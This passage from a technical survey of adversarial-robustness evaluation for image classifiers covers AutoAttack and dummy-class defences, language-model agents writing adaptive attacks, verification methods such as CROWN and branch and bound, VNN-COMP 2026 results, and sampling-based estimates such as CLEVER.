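| Xiao and colleagues (k-winners-take-all) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
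| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |

The k-winners-take-all network is designed to disrupt gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many units on or off. FAB found no adversarial examples, while random search reduced the accuracy to 20.44%. The attacks together reduce accuracy further than any one alone because they succeed on different images. For Mądry and colleagues' network, by contrast, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other.

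Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the network's inventors had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was from 64.25% to 0%, for a network that classifies MNIST digits. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the inventors had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

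They also tested nine configurations of networks with random components, and accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven. The standard version was unsuitable for these networks, so the team had to average each APGD gradient over 20 random draws, change Square Attack and leave out FAB. An evaluation without hand-tuning is therefore possible only if the defence fits the assumptions of the four attacks.

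Even for ordinary networks, Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. The RobustBench leaderboard covers more than 120 defended networks and lists the best known accuracy for each beside its accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used this leaderboard as its test bed.

Some of the known gaps come from gradients that exist but are poorly balanced. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, summarises work by Guo and colleagues, who found that one part of a loss can dominate the gradient and pull the search in a poor direction. Their attack treats the parts separately and beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Talluri also cites Kassis and colleagues, who re-examined defences that use an image generator to remove perturbations. These defences failed once the attack used correct gradients and enough random draws.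 Athalye and colleagues had described the same combination of stochastic and badly behaved gradients in 2018.

### A defence with a decoy class

AutoAttack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. In a dummy-class defence, a network for K classes has 2K outputs, one real and one dummy for each class. The network learns to give a clean image its real label and an adversarial image the dummy label of the same class. At inference, a final rule converts each dummy label back into the real one, so a cat image labelled "dummy cat" still counts as a cat.

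If an attack aims only to lower the score of "cat" below some other score, "dummy cat" will usually end up with the highest score, because training has made that the easiest result to produce. This satisfies the attack's objective, but the final answer is still correct. An error requires some other class to score higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat".

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote a loss that lowers both scores at once. It weights them according to which is currently higher, with a smooth transition between the two. They tested three defences of this type on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, with ε = 8/255 throughout:

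| Defence | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, new attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT + DUCAT | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART + DUCAT | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency-AT + DUCAT | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

Against the first defence on CIFAR-10, the new attack was more effective in three steps than AutoAttack was in 4,900. A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different figures for this defence, 56.80% and 26.42%, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The conclusion still holds, because even the smaller drop is about 29 points.

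A simpler fix might be to merge each real output with its dummy before running AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the merged output is not enough, but they don't report a separate result for it. So we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from AutoAttack's objective and how much from its search.

The gradients in this case correctly guide the attack towards optimising its loss, so they are not masked in the usual sense. The case supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that an attacker has to understand a defence before attacking it. Inventors can also design a defence around a fixed attack, and a defence can score well by exploiting the attack's assumptions even if its inventors didn't intend this.

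### Language models as attackers

If an adaptive attack requires understanding the defence, a language model might be able to write one after reading the paper and the code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. The model receives a description of a defence and its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The score is easy to check because it depends only on how many of those images the defended network misclassifies.

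The team narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code. Even after a few hours of work, most of the code would not run, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 implementations from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten real defences to be as easy to understand as possible.

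An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. The agent that did best on the research implementations broke 21% of them, but only 54% of the exercises. So the agents often found an attack when the code was clean, but much less often when they also had to work with a real research project's code. Giving the agent a paper that described a successful attack on the defence did not significantly improve its results.

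These figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are much better at programming. The low scores do not show that the remaining defences are robust. Carlini and colleagues note that later work had already shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, some of which are in the collection. They also warn that a successful attack on one of their implementations does not refute the original defence, because they may have chosen poor settings or simplified it.

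With a capable automated attacker of this kind, researchers could no longer skip adaptive attacks on the grounds that they take too much expert time. They could also retest old defences whenever a better model appeared. The attacks would still give only a lower bound on adversarial risk.

### Checks on an attack-based figure

Although nobody can compute the exact inner maximum, some of its properties are known in advance. An attack whose results violate them must have missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

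- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative search can include the same step and then continue, so it should do at least as well.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access. Access adds information and takes nothing away.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. They suggest trying at least 100,000 random points.
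- Raising ε does not raise the success rate. A larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, so the true maximum cannot fall, and a much larger ε should make many more attacks succeed.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success. Every image can then become any other, so the accuracy of any classifier that uses at least two labels is exactly zero.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in the paper that introduced it. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. These results therefore already showed about a quarter of the later drop from 80% to 30%.

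Athalye and colleagues point out that the signs may not cover every case of masked gradients. Passing all five checks makes large errors less likely, but a network can pass them and still have adversarial examples that every attack missed.

The steadiness of the gradients during an attack is a poor measure of a network's robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD against small networks that classify Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing. The study compared ordinary training with adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 0.2. When the attack used ε = 0.1, successive gradients initially pointed in similar directions for one adversarially trained network (a similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical directions) but not for the other (0.20), yet the two networks had almost the same robust accuracy, 73.0% and 75.3%.

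Durgule also reports that the loss curves of the two networks looked alike although their robust accuracies differed by 60 points. This comparison is less convincing because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, whereas the 60-point gap is at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies differ by only about 2 points, so one would expect similar curves. The number of steps before the first error separated the networks best. But the share of images still classified correctly after all the steps is practically the robust accuracy, so this measure adds little independent evidence.

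Durgule takes the fact that the loss levelled off within 20 steps as a sign that PGD had nearly converged. This inference is not safe, because PGD also levelled off in Croce and Hein's experiments, and APGD then found higher losses on the same networks. Durgule's results come from one small architecture and one data set, and the study did not use AutoAttack.

A more useful check is to run the same attack on a network known to be vulnerable. An attack that leaves an undefended network with an accuracy of 72%, as in Uesato and colleagues' comparison, cannot support any claim about a defended one. Further precautions follow from the failures described above:

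- Attack the complete defence, including any cleaning, random choice or conversion of labels.
- Confirm that reaching the attack's goal always means a wrong final answer.
- Design the last attack after the defence is final, as one would keep a test set until the end.
- Include at least one attack without gradients.
- Combine attacks image by image. If each of two attacks leaves 50% of images standing, but they succeed on different images, the robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.
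- State the norm, the value of ε and the attacker's access to the network, and publish the code and the trained network so that others can try.

Even after all these precautions, an evaluation can miss some adversarial error, and the amount is usually unknown. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's list, a separate proof certifies an accuracy under attack of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack left 93.96%, so it missed at most 0.64 percentage points of error. Most networks in the list have no such proof.

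### Which defences get tested again

The re-evaluations do not show what share of published defences would fail, because none of the teams drew a random sample. Uesato and colleagues chose four defences because they expected them to fail. All four did, which supports their way of spotting obscurity but is weak evidence about defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues selected theirs for variety and kept only one from any group they expected to fail for the same reason. They report every defence they selected, so they did not hide failed attempts, but their thirteen are still not a representative sample of the field.

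Athalye and colleagues' study is the closest to a census because it covers one conference almost completely, but it has only nine papers from a single year and leaves out the defences with proofs. Croce and Hein's collection is the largest, but it contains only defences whose inventors supplied a network or working code, and several inventors did not reply when asked. If inventors with weaker defences were less willing to share, defences overall have performed worse than the published results indicate.

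Incentives may skew the published record in the other direction. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so papers on attacks tend to report many defeats together. An attacker who fails to break a defence after a month has even less to publish. The literature therefore contains many successful attacks and few documented failures, and a defence that nobody has broken may have survived serious attempts or may never have faced any.

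## Verification as a bound from above

An attack examines only some points of each perturbation set, so it can miss the worst one. A verifier computes a bound that holds at every point of the set. For an image with correct label y, it tries to prove that the margin z_y − z_j over every other class j stays positive throughout the perturbation set. If the proof succeeds, the worst-case 0-1 loss for that image is 0. If it fails, the worst-case loss may still be 0, but counting it as 1 keeps the estimate from being too low. The share of test images without a proof is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial error rate on those images.

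Bounds on the margins also give an upper bound on the cross-entropy, which can be written as

log(1 + Σ e^(−(z_y − z_j))), with the sum over all classes j other than y.

The loss falls as any margin rises, so replacing each margin with a proven lower bound gives an upper bound on the loss everywhere in the set.

### Four bounds for a two-unit network

A network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This output equals |x|, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

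| Method | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | 2 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 |
| Interval arithmetic after one split at x = 0 | 1 |

Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each unit. Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 2. This bound is correct but too loose for the proof, because the two units can't both be 1 for the same x.

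The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of its output a = max(0, z) lies inside the triangle

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the sum.

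Splitting the input range at 0 also works. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. Interval arithmetic then gives a bound of 1 on each half, and the larger of the two bounds holds for the whole range. Practical verifiers combine quickly computed bounds, tighter relaxations and splitting.

### Interval bounds

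Interval bound propagation (IBP) repeats the interval calculation layer by layer. If each input of a weighted sum lies within r_i of a centre c_i, the sum lies within Σ|w_i|r_i of its value at the centre. A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bounds can loosen quickly with depth. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. The two layers together return the original x and y, but interval arithmetic gives x + y and x − y a range from −2 to 2 each, and then gives x and y the same range. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so ten pairs make the range 1,024 times as wide, even though the network's outputs equal its inputs.

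### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by expressing each bound as a linear function of the input. CROWN, the method behind several current verifiers, works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output, for example one margin, as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. To get an upper bound, replace each unit that has a positive weight by the upper edge of its triangle, and each unit that has a negative weight by a line αz below the ReLU, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
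3. Substitute the formula for z in terms of the layer before, collect the terms, and repeat until only the network's input is left.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set, which for an ℓ∞ box means adding ε times the sum of the absolute weights to its value at the centre.

The triangles require a range for every hidden unit, so the method first computes these ranges layer by layer in the same way. The method uses only matrix operations, which run quickly on graphics processors.

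The choice of α matters. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1/2 and then stays there, so its maximum on [−1, 1] is 1/2. Interval arithmetic gives 1. The linear bound is

(x + 1)/2 − α(x − 1/2),

whose maximum is 1 for α = 0, 3/2 for α = 1 and 3/4 for α = 1/2. Every α gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a good value by gradient descent and stop at any time. This refinement is α-CROWN. In the example it can't do better than 3/4, and a linear program that uses both triangles in full also gives 3/4.

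### A limit on treating units one at a time

Salman and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied how much such bounds could improve. They showed that a large family of methods, including linear bound propagation, solves the same kind of relaxed problem with varying accuracy. For ReLU networks with given ranges for the hidden units, the family's tightest bound comes from the linear program with a full triangle for every unit. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve this program exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The optimal relaxation closed little of the gap between the existing proofs and the results of PGD, so better optimisation within the family can't remove most of it.

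The function max(x, y) shows where the limit comes from. A network can compute it as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. The triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is bounded by (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1. The ReLU is 0 at that point, but the triangle allows 1/2 because the triangle bound depends only on the difference x − y, which is also 0 at many other points.

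Later work examined two ways around this. The first, used in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020), is to relax a unit together with the separate inputs that feed it. In the example, this adds the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x is at most 1, and the bound drops to the correct value of 1. The second is to look for a different network that computes the same function and is easier to analyse. However, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2024) proved that no ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every input box. Mao et al. (2024) extended the negative result to relaxations that treat several units jointly. These are tighter, but they are still not exact for every network unless the verifier also splits the input region or adds suitable units.

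### Exact methods and their cost

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU exactly. It adds a variable s for each unit that can switch, with s = 1 if the unit is active and s = 0 if it isn't:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, these conditions force a = z, and if s = 0, they force a = 0. With all units encoded this way, a standard solver can find the true maximum. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the four conditions leaves exactly the triangle. The solver starts from this relaxed problem and gets closer to the exact one by fixing one s after another to 0 or 1.

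Branch and bound is the general form of this search. The verifier computes an upper bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks a unit that can be either active or inactive, creates a subproblem for each case, and bounds each separately. It drops any subproblem whose bound is good enough and splits the rest again. The search ends when the verifier finds a real adversarial example or when no subproblems remain, which completes the proof.

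One split is enough in both examples with loose triangles. On the half with x ≥ y, max(x, y) is x, which is at most 1, and the other half is symmetric. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), the output is 0 if the first unit is inactive. If it is active, the linear bound becomes x − α(x − 1/2), which equals 1/2 everywhere when α = 1.

IBP and linear bound propagation run in polynomial time but are not exact. Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound are exact for ReLU networks if they run to the end, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as active or inactive. Their running time can grow exponentially because each unit that can switch may double the number of subproblems, and NP-hardness makes this growth hard to avoid. But if the bounds are tight enough to rule out every subproblem once 12 units are fixed, there are only about 4,000 subproblems at that depth. Developers therefore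 work hard to tighten bounds, even though these are not exact themselves. Curved functions, such as the softmax in a transformer, stay nonlinear however often they are split, so the bounds only approach the true value as the pieces shrink.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results, for 13 tools run on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark should normally total at most six hours. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for giving up and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Since nobody knows the right answer to most instances, the organisers accept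 a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. It adds the conditions from each split to the linear bounds and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. This share says little about image classifiers, because nearly a third of the instances concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Its results on four image benchmarks vary much more:

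| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved | Solved in 2026 | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. If the organisers drew new images each year, chance alone would typically move a share based on 200 instances by three to five points. The rise on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably real progress, but the one-point changes on TinyImageNet and the transformers are too small to indicate progress or decline. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, did slightly better than the winner on TinyImageNet, with 89.0%.

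None of these shares is a certified accuracy. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a basic linear bound could settle, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Because of this filtering, the results also show how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then linear bounds without splitting, proved no instance on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

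The transformers are small, with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 59.78% and 62.21%. The perturbation limit is 1/255, an eighth of the usual value for CIFAR-10. Even so, the winner could not settle 77 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The proofs may be correct, but I would not rely on them because the competition provides no independent check. The benchmark's designers had removed every image on which PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, found an adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 instances, so a program that always answered "robust" would also have scored 100%. ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave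 ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved most of its instances in under 20 seconds. Some of these instances allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on how many units can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation set and how much the bounds loosen from layer to layer.

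The competition also includes 100 networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks. Ordinary 3SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily, so this result is consistent with the hardness proofs.

### Certified accuracy on whole test sets

Another benchmark in the same competition started from complete test sets. Its proposer trained six convolutional networks with a method that makes networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Images on which the verifier ran out of time remain undecided, so the true robust accuracy on the test set lies between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts, provided the verifier's other answers are correct:

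| Images and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
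| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At ε = 8/255, the adversarial error on the test set is known to within about 1.3 percentage points, which no attack alone could establish. However, this precision comes with low accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 73.71% accurate under attack at the same ε, about twice the certified figures here, but that number is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

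Verification also takes a lot of computation. The 2,994 timeouts among the 60,000 images alone took about 35 days of running time. For the competition, the proposer chose 60 of these images across all levels of difficulty, with an average time limit of six minutes per image, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

### Attacks compared with exact answers

Exact methods can measure how much an attack misses on networks small enough for them to finish. Marro and Lombardi did this for the distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. Any adversarial example that an attack finds is at least this far away, so an attack can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it. In their experiments on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance to the closest example found by any of seven attacks was on average 2.04%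 to 4.65% greater than the exact distance.

An error of this size has little effect on robust accuracy, because it can make an image pass as robust by mistake only if the image's true distance is just below ε. If the distances were spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, and the attacks overestimated every one by 4.65%, about 2% of the images would be misjudged. A few large misses could produce a similar average error. If the attacks doubled the distance for one image in 25 and got the rest exactly right, the average error would be 4%. Many such misses are unlikely, though, because the attacks' results also predicted the exact distances closely, with an average R² (the share of the variation explained) above 0.99.

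The competition results are similar. The PGD search in SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as any other tool. On TinyImageNet it found 35, while Vibecheck found 39 and proved another 139 instances. This simple attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least four of the 178 images that Vibecheck settled, or about 2%.

These results may not carry over to larger networks. An exact answer is available only where the verifier finishes, and it finishes most easily where few units switch. There the network is close to linear, which also makes it easy to attack. Attacks may miss most on the images that take the verifier too long, and nobody can check this without an exact answer. An attack's error also depends on how the network responds to its search. Several defences in the previous section kept high accuracy against one attack and lost nearly all of it to another,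 so a given attack's error can be far above 5% on networks with masked gradients.

SoundnessBench, a benchmark of networks built to contain hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find, shows how large the error can get. Of the 60 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45, while the PGD search in SuperSimple found none. These networks are artificial, but they show that an attack that does well on ordinary networks can fail completely on others of similar size.

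Marro and Lombardi also proposed using exact search after training. Their defence, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on each input as it arrives and flags the input if the classifier gives a different answer at some point within ε. Suppose an adversary moves an image x by at most ε to a point x′ where the answer is wrong. Since x is within ε of x′ and has a different answer, an exact search from x′ is certain to flag x′. The defence also flags genuine inputs close to the boundary, and it loses its guarantee if the search is a heuristic attack that can miss x. Counter-Attack shows that certificates need not be limited to test images, but a search that may take 1,000 seconds per image is too slow for most uses.

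### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in a different order can therefore compute different outputs from the same weights. A proof about the ideal network does not strictly cover either program, and rounding inside the verifier can also make a bound slightly too low.

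Kaulen and colleagues met this problem in 2025, when the same counterexample gave different outputs on different hardware and sometimes violated the property on only one of them. They published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of 10^−6. The choice changed the winner on CIFAR-100. A tool named NNV had claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. Under the exact rule both received full credit. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and it fell from first place to last. (NNV's developers also say that one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.)

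For 2026 the organisers fixed one reference program for running the networks. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed set. If its output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any competing proof. If the output does so only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but competing proofs stand. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of borderline cases still depends on the details of the reference program.

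Rounding matters only when a margin is almost zero. A verifier can guard against it by requiring each margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, rather than just zero. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding in its calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Programming errors are a separate risk. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which could be an invalid counterexample or a false proof. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck had none, although an AI coding assistant wrote it over two months. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but a branch-and-bound proof can involve thousands of subproblems, and users currently have to trust the program that produced it. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program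 can check.

### Why an unverified network may still be robust

A failed proof can mean that an adversarial example exists, that the bounds are too loose or that time ran out. For the network that computes max(x, y), the output never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.2.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is written as well as on the function it computes. For any x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x equals 0, so adding it to a network's output changes nothing. If x ranges from −1 to 1, however, the triangle relaxation only bounds this expression by 1/2, and the verifier has two more units to split. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, uses this idea to rewrite networks so that they compute the same function with more units that can switch. The rewritten networks have the same adversarial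 risk but are harder to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances of this benchmark, while PyRAT solved 78%.

A network with lower certified accuracy is not necessarily less robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, a range that contains the standard network's entire range. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, and its lower score could come entirely from its larger number of timeouts. Counting timeouts as failures gives a valid upper bound on adversarial risk, but an evaluation should report them separately from images with a known adversarial example, because more computing time could still either verify those images or find adversarial examples for them.

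## Estimates from random sampling

When a verifier runs out of time, researchers can randomly sample points from the perturbation set. This only requires running the network, so it works for networks of any size or design. However, random sampling estimates the share of the set on which the classifier fails, whereas the worst-case 0-1 loss depends only on whether the set contains any failure.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose this share as a measure of robustness in its own right. For an input that the network classifies correctly, they give each point x′ of the perturbation set a score, the highest logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. The failure probability is then

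P(score(x′) ≥ 0), with x′ drawn at random, usually uniformly, from the perturbation set.

If the classifier fails on one millionth of the set, each sample misses the failures with probability 0.999999, so a million independent samples all miss them with probability about 37%. A million samples without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failing share is below about three in a million, but no number of samples can show that it is zero.

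In high dimensions, errors can occupy a share of the perturbation set far too small for random sampling to find. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Fixing whether each value moves up or down leaves only 2^−3072 of the image's ℓ∞ perturbation set, or about 10^−925, so random sampling will in practice never reach that part. A gradient attack can reach it in one step because the gradient gives a direction for every pixel value.

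### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate small failure probabilities with multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s that breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

1. Draw N random points of the perturbation set and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the top tenth of the points reach.
3. Discard the other points and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes the score below the threshold.
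5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new points until the threshold reaches 0.

The estimate is the product of the fraction of points that survived each round and the fraction of failures in the final set. If a tenth of the points survive each of eight rounds and 30% of the next set are failures, the estimate is 0.3 × 10^−8, or three in a billion. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per round, this takes about 80 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 33 billion runs to produce 100 failures on average.

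The team tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and that the other 328 could not. Multilevel splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of them even with 10 billion samples. Both methods reported zero for the other 328, which was expected because they only report failures they have found.

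If a property never fails, the threshold never reaches 0, so the algorithm needs a floor below which it stops and reports zero. In an experiment on MNIST, Webb and colleagues set this floor at e^−250, or about 10^−109. They tracked a network while training it for robustness at ε up to 0.1 and found that, after about 20 passes through the data, it became less robust at ε = 0.3. The verifier they used for comparison ran out of memory at ε = 0.3.

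An adversary could still exploit failure regions whose share of the perturbation set is below even a floor of 10^−109. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the part of the set in which every pixel moves in a prescribed direction makes up only about 10^−236 of it. Splitting can also miss larger failure regions if the surrounding scores do not lead towards them, a weakness it shares with local search in an attack. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, for whom the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

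### CLEVER and the steepest gradient

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used random samples to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their score, CLEVER, is based on a valid inequality. Let g(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus that of another class, and let L be the largest dual norm of g's gradient within distance R of x. Within that region, g cannot fall by more than L per unit of distance, so a perturbation smaller than both g(x)/L and R cannot change the answer to the other class.

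But L is a maximum over infinitely many points, and CLEVER only estimates it. The algorithm computes the gradient at 1,024 random points, keeps the largest value, and does this 500 times. It then fits a distribution to the 500 maxima. According to extreme value theory, if the rescaled distribution of the maxima approaches a limit as the samples grow, that limit belongs to one of three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER takes the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of L, which may exceed every gradient it computed.

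The maxima fitted this family well for nearly every image the team tested. However, a test of fit mainly checks the bulk of a distribution, while the score depends on where the distribution ends. If the gradient is largest in a region that makes up 10^−12 of the ball, 512,000 samples will almost certainly miss it.

A valid lower bound cannot exceed the size of a perturbation that fools the network, so a successful attack can show that a score is too high. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score was larger than the perturbation found by an attack for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. For two other ImageNet networks, the ℓ2 score was too high for at most 4% of the images. In the ℓ∞ norm, no score exceeded the perturbation found by an attack, but the average scores were at most about a third of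 the size of those perturbations.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network's answers barely change, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score, as if its output were constant. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss all of them. He also pointed out that rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and that nothing in the score indicates when this happens.

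Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know what their network contains. A designer can treat the staircase as the identity when computing gradients, as BPDA does in an attack. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 when the network first reduced the number of colour levels, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Masking the gradients therefore no longer raised the score. This answers the objection when the designer knows about the masking, but not when rounding goes unnoticed. The score is also still an estimate that can be too high.

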